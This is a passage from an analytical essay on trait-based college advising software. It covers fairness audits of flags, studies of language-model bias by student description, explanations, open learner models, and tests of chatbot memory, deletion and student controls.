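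The college can show each volunteer two unnamed profiles, their own and one based on another volunteer's scores, and ask which is theirs. This is a better test than asking students whether their profile sounds right. Out of 100 volunteers, about 50 would choose correctly by guessing, and anything up to 60 could easily be luck. If students can't identify their own profiles, the profiles are too vague to base advice on.

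### Lighter loads and closed courses

The lighter load that Borchers and colleagues suggest for students like Owen might protect him, because he could lose a scholarship after a bad term. But taking four courses could mean putting off organic chemistry, which would delay every course that requires it.

Even if a lighter load reduces failures, it isn't clearly the better choice. Suppose Owen has a 15% chance of failing each course if he takes five, and a 5% chance if he takes four (invented figures). He would pass 4.25 courses on average with five and 3.8 with four, so he would graduate sooner with the heavier load. But if the failures are independent, he would pass everything in only 44% of terms with five courses, compared with 81% with four. If his scholarship requires him to pass every course, he should take four. If he is paying rent and needs to graduate, five may be worth the risk.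 The adviser can't tell from his personality score which of these matters to him.

Gating goes further by using the score to keep a student out of a course. Borchers and colleagues, who argue for using traits in advising, reject gating as stigmatising or needlessly restrictive. The correlation between conscientiousness and grades, about 0.27, supports their view. If a college barred the least conscientious 16% of students from a course, about a third of those barred would have got above-average grades in it, assuming that both measures follow a bell curve. The college would never find out, because the students it kept out would have no grades in the course.

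Prerequisites also keep students out, but they are based on knowledge the course needs, and a student who lacks one can take it. Owen can't become more conscientious by passing a course before next autumn. For the same reason, Borchers and colleagues compare traits with other characteristics people don't choose, which fairness research treats with particular care.

### Groups that score differently

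Borchers and colleagues cite large surveys across many cultures in which women usually score higher on average than men on every Big Five trait except openness, where the averages don't differ. The largest gap is in neuroticism. They don't give the sizes of the gaps, but a modest gap in averages becomes a large one at the extremes. Suppose women average 0.4 standard deviations higher on neuroticism, and software sends gentler feedback to the highest-scoring 16% of students. About 21% of women and 11% of men would get the gentler feedback.

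That would happen even if the questionnaire measured men and women equally well and the software never knew anyone's gender. Whether this is unfair depends on what the gentler version contains. If it left out advice on what to revise, as the encouraging messages to Japanese pupils often did, nearly twice as many women as men would miss that advice.

Behavioural proxies can create gaps between groups that don't differ in personality. Borchers and colleagues point out that students with off-campus jobs tend to register later and are disproportionately from minority groups or the first in their family to go to college. A student with a disability may be waiting to hear whether she can have a note-taker, and one whose parents didn't go to university may not know that popular courses fill up within hours. The software would record the same late enrolment in all these cases.

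Leaving demographic details out of the data doesn't prevent unequal treatment, because ordinary records can still reflect them. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a review of risks from language models in education, describes a study in which institutional data contributed most to an algorithm's bias, particularly bias by disability, age and gender.

### When only the description changes

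Language models introduce another problem. In several experiments from 2025 and 2026, researchers gave a model the same work or case and changed only the description of the student.

*Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026) is the most relevant study for a college that uses traits. It had four models comment on 600 essays by American eighth-graders. Some prompts added a sentence about the student, such as that he was unmotivated, had a learning disability or was Hispanic. The comments differed with the description, even though the essays were identical. The models were enthusiastic with "unmotivated" students, using words like "let's" and "love", and criticised the clarity and structure of "motivated" students' essays more directly. They urged students described as having a learning disability to write shorter, simpler sentences, and made more corrections to the English of students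 described as Hispanic.

Tan and colleagues measured the shift by counting how often the models used the 20 words most typical of each kind of feedback. The "unmotivated" words rose from 5.8% of the counted words to about 10%. Some of that rise was inevitable, because they picked the words from the same feedback they then measured. Stronger evidence is that describing the student in the prompt often had about ten times as much effect as the actual characteristics of the student who wrote the essay. The models were from 2024 or earlier, and nobody checked whether the feedback helped anyone write better. But "unmotivated" is very close to "low conscientiousness", and in the Japanese experiment cheerful feedback did worse than plain feedback.

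In *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026) asked six newer models to act as a school counsellor and answer multiple-choice questions about invented students, collecting 243,000 answers. When the only detail given was that the student was low-income, the models rated the student's prospects after graduation 0.59 points lower on a four-point scale than when the description was just "a student". They rated an affluent student's prospects 0.39 points higher, so the gap between the two was almost a full point.

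More detail reduced the bias, from an average of 0.19 points when the models had only vague descriptions to 0.07 when they had grades and attendance. A trait label is a vague description, so a college that sends "low conscientiousness" without Owen's grades and working hours leaves the model to guess. Detail didn't help every model, though. DeepSeek Reasoner was as biased with ordinary grades as most others were without them. GPT-5.2 was the least biased, with no significant difference for 13 of the 14 groups.

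About 85% of the group comparisons, pooled across models, showed no significant difference. The biases that did appear didn't always follow the usual prejudices. The models rated African-American girls higher than the unlabelled student when recommending colleges, and they defended almost every labelled group when the description was negative and vague. A college therefore can't predict which students its software will treat differently, so it has to test the software.

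Other experiments changed the student's background and looked at explanations, tutoring and choice of university:

- Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding Disadvantage*, asked four models to explain science and maths problems to students with different backgrounds in India and the United States. Between the most and least privileged profiles, the reading level of the explanations differed by up to 2.55 school grades. The formulas behind this figure count the length of words and sentences, so a lower score may just mean a clearer explanation.
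- Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues (2026), in *EduFair-Bench*, compared five AI tutors, with a language model playing the pupil. The tutors' methods varied most with the pupil's first language and immigration background. More capable models weren't fairer, and training a model specifically to tutor moved the bias from one teaching behaviour to another.
- Shailya, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Where Should I Study?*, sent three models 10,800 requests for university recommendations. The models systematically favoured universities in richer, mostly Western countries.

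Zhao and colleagues count a gap as meaningful when their measure, which runs from −1 to 1, is at least 0.10 from zero. They average the gaps ignoring their signs, so random variation can't cancel out. For GPT-5-mini, which they tested on 150 physics questions, chance alone would produce an average of about 0.075. Its score of 0.206 for first language in physics is well above that, but a score just over 0.10 means little.

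Colleges can avoid much of this by keeping the label out of the prompt. The software can turn Owen's score into a setting and ask the model for "a week-by-week plan for five courses", without describing him. Staff can then run the same kind of experiment on the finished system by taking a few hundred student records, changing one detail at a time, and comparing the number of courses the system recommends and the share of messages that contain a concrete next step. They need to repeat the test after every model update.

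### An audit of 1,000 students

Suppose a college with 1,000 students, 300 of whom have jobs, uses something like the delay index to flag students who enrol late as poor planners. In both groups, those with jobs and those without, 20% are poor planners, and the flag catches 80% of them. Among students who are not poor planners, it also flags 10% of those without jobs and 40% of those with jobs, who often enrol late because they are waiting to learn their shifts.

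| | No job | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 700 | 300 |
| Poor planners | 140 | 60 |
| Poor planners the flag catches | 112 | 48 |
| Other students | 560 | 240 |
| Other students the flag wrongly picks | 56 | 96 |
| All flags | 168 | 144 |
| Share of flags that are right | 67% | 33% |

This flag classifies 808 of the 1,000 students correctly, so a vendor could truthfully advertise it as 81% accurate. But software that never flagged anyone would be 80% accurate, because 800 of the students plan well. The overall figure also does not show that two-thirds of the flags on students without a job are correct, compared with one-third of the flags on students with a job.

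#### Errors and calibration by group

The college should compare both kinds of error, missed students and wrong flags, in each group. Here the flag misses 20% of poor planners in both groups, but the rate of wrong flags is 10% in one group and 40% in the other. A check that counted only missed students would not detect this difference.

A flag is calibrated if it means the same thing whoever gets it. The share of flags that are right is:

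p × c / (p × c + (1 − p) × w)

where p is the share of poor planners in the group, c is the share of them the flag catches, and w is the share of other students it wrongly picks. For working students, that is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.32), or 33%.

In this example the college could fix both problems by reducing wrong flags among working students to 10%, but only because the two groups have equal shares of poor planners. If 30% of working students were poor planners, equal error rates would make their flags right 77% of the time, compared with 67% for everyone else. No imperfect flag can have both equal error rates and equal calibration when the groups have different shares of poor planners, so the college would then have to choose. Equal rates of wrong flags matter more if a flag leads to something unwelcome, while calibration matters more if an adviser has to interpret the flag.

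Asking flagged students one question, such as whether they enrolled late because of work, may help more than adjusting the formula. If the answers removed three-quarters of the wrong flags in each group and none of the correct ones, the share of flags that were correct would rise to 89% for students without jobs and 67% for students with jobs.

To calculate any of this, the college needs to know which students really plan badly, and it usually finds out from a questionnaire that volunteers answer. The results are less precise for small groups. With 240 organised working students, the 40% figure has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way. If a college had only 24 organised students with a registered disability, the margin would be about 20 points, so it would need to combine several years of data.

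#### Benefit and missing answers

A flag can be equally accurate for all students and still help only some of them. Suppose a planning reminder raises the grades of students without jobs by 0.10 of a grade point but does nothing for students with jobs, because their problem is a shift that clashes with the lecture. The average gain would be 0.07, which would look like a modest success. A trial would reveal the difference only if it reported the gain for each group, as Borchers and colleagues recommend.

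Such a trial has to be large, so several colleges would have to pool their results. With 700 students in one group and 300 in the other, a single college would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap in benefit only if the gap were about 0.39 standard deviations, far more than a reminder is likely to achieve. Finding no significant difference among 1,000 students is therefore weak evidence that the groups benefit equally.

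Missing answers can also distort an audit, because some kinds of students opt in less often. Suppose only half of the organised working students answer the questionnaire, and the flag is wrong for 40% of those who do. The error rate among all organised working students could then be anywhere from 20%, if the flag is right about everyone who didn't answer, to 70%, if it is wrong about all of them. The college should publish that range alongside the 40%.

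#### When to stop

The college should write its stopping rules before it sees any results, since people who have spent a year building a tool will find reasons to keep it. There is no accepted standard, but these limits seem reasonable:

- If fewer than 80% of flags are right in any group, the flag can't influence how many courses anyone recommends. The example fails in both groups.
- If one group gets wrong flags at more than twice the rate of another, and the gap is too large to be chance, the flag goes back for repair. The example fails here too, at four times the rate.
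- If fewer than half of a group's students answer the questionnaire, the college treats the flag as untested for that group.
- If a trial finds that any group does worse with tailored advice than with ordinary advice, tailoring stops at once.

When a rule is broken, the college should switch the flag off for everyone. Switching it off only for working students would leave the 48 poor planners among them without help that other poor planners still get.

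### The cost of withholding help

Switching off a biased flag can also hurt the students it was biased against. Suppose the college has 312 spare advising appointments and offers one to each student the flag picks. It would reach 160 of the 200 poor planners, compared with about 62 if it gave out the appointments at random. Using the flag, working students would get 46% of the appointments despite being 30% of students, so the bias would work in their favour if the appointments are useful. If advisers instead responded to the flag by recommending a lighter load, the same errors would push 96 organised working students towards a slower degree.

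Uniform advice isn't neutral either, because a student whose mother is a lecturer gets tailored advice at home, while one who works during office hours may get none. Human advisers also have biases. Hill and Jones cite an experiment in which school counsellors rated Black girls as the least prepared for an advanced course, even when their transcripts were identical to other students'. A college can test its software on thousands of cases in an afternoon, which it can't do with its advisers.

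This is a strong argument for giving students more help, but a weaker one for using traits to decide who gets it. If the help is a reminder that costs almost nothing, the college can send it to all 1,000 students and reach all 200 poor planners, including the 40 the flag misses. The flag is useful only when help is scarce. The college can then use it to choose whom to invite, while reserving some appointments for students who ask and keeping the flag out of decisions about course loads. A working student who doesn't need the appointment can turn it down.

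## Explaining the advice and giving the student control

A working student invited to an advising appointment needs to know why the college picked her. If the letter mentions that she enrolled late, she can reply that she was waiting for her work schedule. The college then learns in a day that it misread her late enrollment, a mistake that an audit might take a year to catch.

### What to tell the student

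Suppose Owen has agreed to let his questionnaire score set the timing of his reminders, and one arrives two weeks before registration closes. The message should answer five questions:

1. Which data did the software use? His 12 answers from October, and not his grades or his chats.
2. What did it infer, and how surely? That he is probably less organised than most students, with a fair chance of error.
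3. How did this change the advice? The reminder came two weeks before the deadline.
4. What would he have got otherwise? The same reminder, three days before the deadline.
5. How can he object? He can press a button to change the timing, or write to a named person about anything else.

The answer on certainty should give Owen's own chance of getting different suggestions on another day. Students were told in the consent notice that the average was about one in six. Owen's chance is higher because he scored 0.8 standard deviations below average, close to the cutoff of a third of a standard deviation below. At a reliability of 0.85, a second score would most likely be about 0.68 below, since extreme scores tend to move towards the average, and it could easily land half a standard deviation either side of that. He therefore has about a one-in-four chance of ending up above the cutoff. For a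 student who scored two standard deviations below average, the chance is about one in 200. The software can work this out for each student.

The college can run the software a second time without the score to find out what it would otherwise have advised. This is easy if the score only picks from a menu of settings, but harder with a chatbot, whose answers can vary even when the input stays the same. Movidi and Russell (2025), in *The Personalization Paradox*, put 12 real advising questions to a prototype advising chatbot in ten configurations, some with information about the user and some without. Personalised answers scored better for reasoning but were less similar to the reference answers, which Movidi and Russell attribute to the similarity measure, because it penalises any answer that departs from a generic one. Personalisation also helped with some kinds of question and made no difference,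 or did harm, with others. Comparing two drafts can therefore show Owen what his score changed, but not whether the advice improved.

The explanation also has to give the real reasons. A chatbot can write a plausible explanation for recommending four courses even if it doesn't match what produced the recommendation. Building the explanation from the settings the software recorded when it made the suggestion is safer. Staff can check the explanation by changing the input given as the reason. If Owen's message attributes the early reminder to his questionnaire, a test account with an average score should get the reminder three days before the deadline.

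### A sample explanation that claims too much

Borchers and colleagues want trait-based systems to give reasons for their advice. In their example, the software would cite the student's past planning and tell her that "starting two weeks earlier reduces drop risk by x%". This is only a template in a position paper, but a vendor could easily copy it.

The word "reduces" implies a cause, but the sample relies on the study of Berkeley enrolment records, which found that late enrollers drop more courses late. Jobs could produce the same pattern. Suppose that 15% of students with jobs and 5% of other students drop a course late, regardless of when they enrol. If 60% of late enrollers have jobs but only 20% of early ones do, 11% of late enrollers and 7% of early ones will drop a course late. The software could then tell Owen that starting earlier reduces his risk by 36%, even though it would make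 no difference. The percentage also makes a gap of four students in a hundred sound much larger than it is.

A college could test the claim by sending a random half of its students the reminder two weeks early. Suppose 30% of them start early, compared with 10% of the other students, and 9.6% drop a course late, compared with 10% of the others. If the reminder works only by getting students to start earlier, the 0.4-point difference comes entirely from the extra 20% who did, and starting earlier cut their risk by two percentage points. That would be worth knowing, but a trial would need roughly 170,000 students to detect a 0.4-point difference reliably, so most colleges will never be able to tell students honestly how much starting earlier reduces their risk.

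They can still write a useful message:

> Registration closes in two weeks. Last year organic chemistry filled up six days before the deadline, so it's worth registering before then. We're writing early because your answers to last October's questionnaire suggest that you sometimes find it hard to get started. That may be wrong, and there's about a one-in-four chance that you'd get different timing if you answered again. Without the questionnaire, we'd have written three days before the deadline. Students who register late drop more courses later on, but we don't know whether registering earlier prevents this. Many of them are waiting to find out their work shifts, and you may be too. You can see or delete your answers, change when we write to you, or ask Maria in the advising office to look at this. She replies within two working days.

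The most persuasive fact in the message is the date when organic chemistry filled up, which has nothing to do with Owen's personality and which the college could tell everyone. If the trait looks unnecessary once the reasons are written out in full, the college may well not need to use it.

### Showing students their own model

Tutoring software usually keeps a model of each student, such as an estimate of which skills she has mastered. If the student can see this model, researchers call it an open learner model. An older review, *Open learner models and learning analytics dashboards*, found that almost 60% of reports of new open learner models relied on a single type of data.

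*Open learner models and pedagogical strategies in higher education* (Robles Mucho, Andrade-Girón and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 26 studies and sorted open learner models by how much the student can do with them. Students can look at an inspectable model, which mainly helps them keep track of their progress. They can challenge a negotiable model, for example by rating their own confidence, which improves their judgement of what they know. They can change an editable model, which helps them set goals but requires some guidance, because people misjudge themselves or get overconfident. In persuasive or adaptive models, the software also recommends what to do next. Most of the studies were not randomised, and the review described their results without pooling them, so it can't show how much an open model would raise grades.

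Negotiation is the most interesting idea for trait profiles. *Towards Mining Creative Thinking Patterns from Educational Data* (2022) describes models in which the student can challenge the software's assessment, and the software responds with a question on the disputed topic. Collins, an early system, recorded the student's assessment alongside its own when they differed. Another system, STyLE-OLM, kept only assessments that both it and the student accepted.

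If the software estimates that Leila can't balance an equation, she can show that it's wrong by balancing one in a quiz. But no quick question can settle whether Owen is disorganised, and asking him the 12 questions again will mostly show how he feels that day. For traits, Collins is the better pattern. The profile page can keep both views, showing "Your answers suggest that you find it hard to get started" beside "Owen says: only when I'm on late shifts".

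Research on open learner models also mostly covers things students are trying to change. A student who sees that she has mastered 60% of a topic knows what to practise, but one who sees that he is in the bottom quarter for conscientiousness doesn't know what to do next and may simply believe the result, as people do with vague personality feedback. A profile page should describe habits and offer settings, and show the ranking only to students who ask for it.

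Giving students a say in what they practise seems to help too. *How Learner Control and Explainable Learning Analytics on Skill Mastery Shape Student Desires to Finish and Avoid Loss in Tutored Practice* (2024) cites studies in which students who could choose tasks from an open model learned more and trusted the software more. It also cites research suggesting that it works best for the student and the software to share the choice.

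### Explanations fitted to the reader

Students often ignore explanations. In *Toward Personalized XAI*, Conati, Barral and colleagues (2021) studied how students responded to explanations in a program that teaches an algorithm for problems such as fitting exams into a timetable without clashes. Students could click a button to find out why the program had given them a hint. Those who clicked it reported trusting the hints more and finding them more helpful. Students low in conscientiousness learned more when the program offered explanations, but highly conscientious students didn't. Students low in need for cognition, the enjoyment of effortful thinking, paid less attention to the explanations.

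Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024), in *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, redesigned the explanations for students who were low in both traits. The first page now opened with the hint, and a box asked students to reconsider if they closed it within 27 seconds. They recruited 39 students who scored below the median on both traits. Sixteen used the old version and 23 used the new one, but the analysis left out three of the 23 because they never got a hint.

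Of the 20 remaining, 14 read further pages, compared with three of the 16 who had the old version. They spent an average of 34 seconds per hint on the explanations, compared with seven. On a test afterwards, they had made 70% of their possible improvement, compared with 20% for the others.

It is hard to believe that a window opening by itself produced that last result, a gap of 2.9 standard deviations. The five-month trial of adaptive practice problems in Taipei achieved 0.15. Bahel and colleagues had small groups, left out some extreme scores, and tested students straight after the session. The reading times are more credible. The box that asked students to reconsider did little, since seven of the ten who saw it closed the explanation anyway.

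The experiment also doesn't show that explanations need to be tailored to personality, because every participant had the personality the explanations were designed for. Perhaps everyone would read more if the first page opened automatically. The earlier finding about highly conscientious students suggests otherwise, but nobody in the later study was highly conscientious.

Bahel and colleagues chose their participants with a personality questionnaire and a test of need for cognition, and they plan to have software detect such traits from what students click and where they look. A college that wanted to be open about its profiles and copied this method would have to profile Owen a second time to explain why it had profiled him the first time. A student who had refused a profile would get the less effective explanation of it.

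The college can avoid this by fitting explanations to what people are doing. Bahel and colleagues describe a study of an AI system for managing a speech impairment, in which patients preferred shorter explanations and clinicians preferred more detailed ones. An advising system could similarly show every student a three-sentence explanation automatically, with the calculation one click away, and show advisers the full version.

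### The Reflective Layer study

Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, studied how people react to seeing what software can infer about them. They built a tool called the Reflective Layer, which uses a language model to infer things a person never stated from their ChatGPT history and shows the messages behind each inference. For example, it might infer from a request for help with a sick-leave email that the writer feels under pressure at work.

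Eighteen regular ChatGPT users in the United States tried the tool on their own chat histories. It read up to 100 recent conversations per person and produced an average of 411 inferences for each. In each of six categories, including interests, relationships and personality, participants picked one inference that stood out to them, and the tool added the most sensitive of the rest. Participants rated 215 inferences in all, then discussed and sketched what they wanted done with them.

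The 18 participants were mostly curious. On a mood questionnaire afterwards, they averaged 4.3 for "interested" and 1.7 for both "upset" and "afraid". One compared the experience to reading a journal. Their average comfort with the inferences was 4.0 out of 5, but 14 of them were uncomfortable with at least one.

Some of the discomfort came from mistakes. Participants found 22 of the 215 inferences both inaccurate and uncomfortable. One participant had pasted in a job advert, and the tool treated a detail from it as a fact about them. It also mistook another participant's one-off request for a habit. An advising chatbot could likewise infer that a student has depression because they asked about an essay question on the subject.

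Accurate inferences could also be unwelcome. Participants rated 15 as accurate but uncomfortable, including one about legal records and gender identity. They also saw no value in the system knowing 23 of the 166 inferences they rated accurate. One participant who used ChatGPT mainly for work didn't want it to remember anything about family.

People were much less comfortable with inferences they found intrusive when those inferences also surprised them. Comfort averaged 1.7 for these, compared with 3.2 for inferences that were intrusive but expected. Only 12 inferences were in the second group, so the gap is a rough estimate, but it suggests that a college should tell students what its software might infer about them before showing them any inferences.

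Comfort also depended on who would use the inference:

| Who uses the inference, and for what | Average comfort, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| The AI company, to improve later conversations | 3.75 |
| Advertisers, to choose ads | 2.58 |
| Other companies' tools, to act on the user's behalf | 2.34 |

Participants felt they had chosen to deal with the AI company but not with the other parties. Several wanted to approve each action a tool took for them. Some worried that advertisers would exploit weaknesses such as health problems or trouble managing time. Trouble managing time is close to what a conscientiousness score describes.

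#### What 18 people can show

Eighteen interviews can show what sorts of objection people have, but they are a poor basis for estimating how common each one is. Even if the participants had been a random sample, 14 out of 18 would be compatible with anything from 55% to 91% of users. In fact, they were keen users, most of whom used ChatGPT every day, and they had volunteered to let a research tool read their conversations, which must have put off the people most likely to be upset.

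The finding that people were less comfortable with advertisers than with the AI company is better supported, because the same people rated the same inferences for both and the gap was more than a point. But each recipient was paired with its own purpose, so the study can't separate dislike of advertisers from dislike of advertising. The researchers also used their own tool, and it is unclear whether ChatGPT would make the same inferences.

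None of this concerned a university with power over the user. Participants had chosen to use ChatGPT and could stop, and it couldn't refuse them a fifth course. Owen's university both holds the profile and acts on it, so his comfort might be closer to the 2.34 for tools that take actions than to the 3.75 for the AI company, though this is a guess. A university could test this by showing a few hundred volunteers their own scores and asking how they would feel if the planning software, their adviser, a lecturer or the retention office used those scores.

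### Controls from weakest to strongest

Borchers and colleagues want students to be able to see, correct and delete their trait data, and to have a real chance to decline the advice. At least eight controls are worth having in an advising system, and any of them can look fine on the settings page but not work.

#### See and correct

A college should at least give Owen a page that shows his profile. The page fails if it leaves things out, for example if he sees "flexible planner" where his adviser sees "low conscientiousness". Staff can check by opening both screens side by side.

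Chatbots make this harder. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the summary of what ChatGPT remembers may be incomplete, and that the sources listed under a reply may not show every factor behind it. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) measured such omissions in June and July 2026. They invented two people with 83 personal details each, worked the details into ordinary conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, and compared each chatbot's memory page with its answers to direct questions.

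ChatGPT's memory page showed 40% of the details, but the chatbot had kept at least 81%. Gemini's and Copilot's pages showed none, yet both chatbots could answer questions about roughly a third. Claude kept the least, and its page showed as much as its answers to questions about specific details. Across the five chatbots, the pages showed about 21 percentage points less than the questions uncovered. A college can run the same test by entering twenty unusual facts into a dummy account and then asking the chatbot for each one.

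When a student corrects their profile, the advice should change too. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a claim in a user's profile may stay active after the system has removed the conversation that supported it. If Owen gives up his supermarket job and tells the chatbot, the workload estimate, the adviser's screen and the next reminder should all show new numbers. Staff can test this by telling the chatbot from a dummy account that the student has quit a job.

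#### Pause and choose the goal

A pause control lets a student stop the tailoring for a while, for instance during exams. It can fail by blocking notices the student still needs, such as a reminder that registration closes on Friday, along with the planning tips. It can also fail if the software later treats two quiet weeks as evidence that the student has stopped trying. To check for both problems, staff can pause one of two identical dummy accounts, see whether the deadline notice still arrives, and compare the two profiles when the pause ends.

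Choosing the goal gives the student more influence over the advice than any control over data. The same workload forecast supports different advice depending on whether Owen wants to graduate on time, protect his scholarship or have one evening a week off. Similarly, Borchers and colleagues suggest placing a student-controlled "fit" indicator next to the workload forecast for a proposed timetable. Choosing a goal is useless if the software maximises grades or retention regardless. Staff can test this by giving one record three different goals and checking whether the recommendations differ. If changing the goal makes no difference across hundreds of records, the software is not using the student's answer.

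#### Switch off

Some students will never find the switch that turns trait-based advice off. ChatGPT's switch is reasonably easy to find, under settings, then personalisation, then memory, but OpenAI notes that the controls vary by plan and region. Administrators can manage the controls in an organisation's workspace, so a student on a college account may not have a switch. A parent can also manage them for a linked teenager's account. The college can test its own switch by giving twenty students two minutes to turn trait-based advice off. Even if all twenty succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as 14%, so the test is worth repeating with students who use a screen reader or a phone.

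A student who turns off personalisation may also get worse advice, since personal information improved the chatbot's reasoning in Movidi and Russell's test. The switches should therefore be separate. With a single "personalisation" switch, Owen could not turn off everything to do with his personality and still get advice that takes his transcript into account.

The third failure is harder to see because it involves old chats. Owen turns off trait-based advice, but the chatbot can still look up a chat from September in which he said he never starts anything on time. In ChatGPT, turning memory off leaves past chats in place, and turning it on again lets the system create new memories from them. The dummy-account test for withdrawn consent would miss this failure unless the test account already has a chat that reveals a trait when staff switch the tailoring off.

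A temporary chat that doesn't use memory is a useful but more limited form of this control. ChatGPT has one, but the user has to choose the unpersonalised setting before starting. If the user later saves the chat, it becomes an ordinary one that memory can use.

#### Delete

ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" button makes the system refer to the information less often but doesn't delete it, although most people would expect it to. Chats and the memories saved from them have to be deleted separately. According to OpenAI, a user who wants to remove a fact completely has to remove it from the memory summary, saved memories, current and archived chats, files and any connected apps. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for another 30 days.

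*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) shows that telling ChatGPT to forget a fact doesn't remove it. Deleting the message that contained the fact isn't enough either, since later replies in the same chat may repeat it.

Jarin and colleagues also tested full deletion by clearing the chats and saved memories, waiting 48 hours and asking again. After ordinary conversations, ChatGPT still answered 27% of direct questions with the right detail, compared with 35% when its saved memories were in place. Copilot went from 25% to 24%. Claude fell from 10% to under 1%, and Gemini from 10% to zero, though Gemini still revealed something in response to about 3% of indirect prompts.

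These figures need some caution. OpenAI warns that deletion takes time to spread through its systems, so a test after 48 hours may be too early. The study had only two invented people, and the results were inconsistent. In a second set of conversations, which included pasted text with phrases such as "remember this", Copilot gave the right detail only 2% of the time after deletion. Still, deletion worked well for some chatbots, so a college can reasonably demand it from a vendor.

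The strictest test of deletion is whether the system behaves as if it had never had the data. *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* (Ramesh, 2026) applied this test to a version of Google's Gemma 3 model whose memory could drop a single exchange. The model revealed fewer deleted answers than one that was only told to forget. But a separate attack could still distinguish the edited memory from one that had never held the exchange, partly because an exchange can influence whatever the model stores after it. The dummy-account test already uses this standard, so staff can repeat that test two days after a deletion and again after the vendor's stated deadline.

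#### Forbid inference

Deleting a profile doesn't stop the software from making another one, so students also need a way to forbid it from estimating their traits at all. Participants in the Reflective Layer study wanted something similar for messages they had written to get a task done, which they didn't regard as descriptions of themselves. Monteiro and colleagues suggest letting users accept or reject each new inference, but at ten seconds each, reviewing the average participant's 411 inferences would take over an hour. A college can avoid this by asking separate permission to infer traits, so that the software doesn't infer them unless the student agrees.

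A student's ban on profiling fails if only some programs apply it. The chatbot may stop inferring traits while the retention office's software still uses enrolment dates as a sign of procrastination. The ban also fails if the refusal itself is used to profile the student, because a model can pick up on differences in behaviour between students who forbid profiling and those who don't. Staff can test for this by giving two dummy accounts the same record, forbidding inference on one and leaving the other at the default. If the two accounts get different advice, some program is using the refusal.

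Students also need control over what the software passes on. Jarin and colleagues had Gemini send emails on behalf of their invented users. When prompts were designed to draw out memories, Gemini included the targeted personal detail 32% of the time, although nobody had mentioned it in that conversation. Over the whole test, it leaked 59 of the 83 details at least once. If an advising assistant emails Owen's chemistry lecturer to ask for an extension, Owen should see the draft first, and the assistant should have no access to his trait scores while writing it.

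#### Reach a human adviser

The strongest control a student can have is access to a human adviser who can change the outcome. This control can fail without anyone noticing, because the adviser may see the same screen as the student and repeat what is on it, lack the authority to change the advice, or answer after registration has closed. Good design also can't fix a shortage of advisers.

To test its objection process, a college can submit a dozen invented objections at different times of the term, some of them well founded, and record how long each takes and what changes. It should also count real objections. If students make 200 in a year and advisers uphold none, the software's advice may be very good, or the objections may be going unread. If no students object, the college should first check that the link for submitting objections works.

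### Overruling an accurate profile

Owen should clearly be able to reject a wrong profile, but the question is harder when the profile is right. Suppose he has taken the long questionnaire several times and always scored 0.8 standard deviations below average. Suppose also that a good trial, which doesn't yet exist, has found that students like him get better grades with four courses, and that he still wants to take five.

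The argument against letting the student switch off the reminders is that the trait his score measures may lead him to the wrong choice. A disorganised student may well switch them off because they are a nuisance, even though he needs them more than most students do. Research on editable learner models found that students need guidance for this reason. The college may also have a stake in the decision if it pays for support when he fails.

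Even an accurate score is weak evidence about what will happen to Owen. At a correlation of 0.27, a student 0.8 standard deviations below average in conscientiousness has about a 41% chance of getting above-average grades. The trial's result would also be an average, and some students like Owen would do fine with five courses. He knows things the college doesn't, such as whether his manager will cut his shifts and how much another term's rent would hurt. He also has to live with the result. If the college can't let students take the risk, an overload rule based on grades is a fairer way to stop them.

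The student should be able to overrule the advice every time, but not edit his score. If he could type in a higher number, the software would go on tailoring its advice, but to traits he doesn't have. It makes more sense to leave the score alone, put his own view next to it and let his choice decide what the software does.

The college can still try to persuade him. It can show him the hours, tell him once that students with similar answers did better with four courses, and ask again next term whether he wants the reminders back. Some facts should reach him whatever he has switched off, including the registration deadline, the last day to drop a course without a fee and the grades he needs to keep his scholarship.
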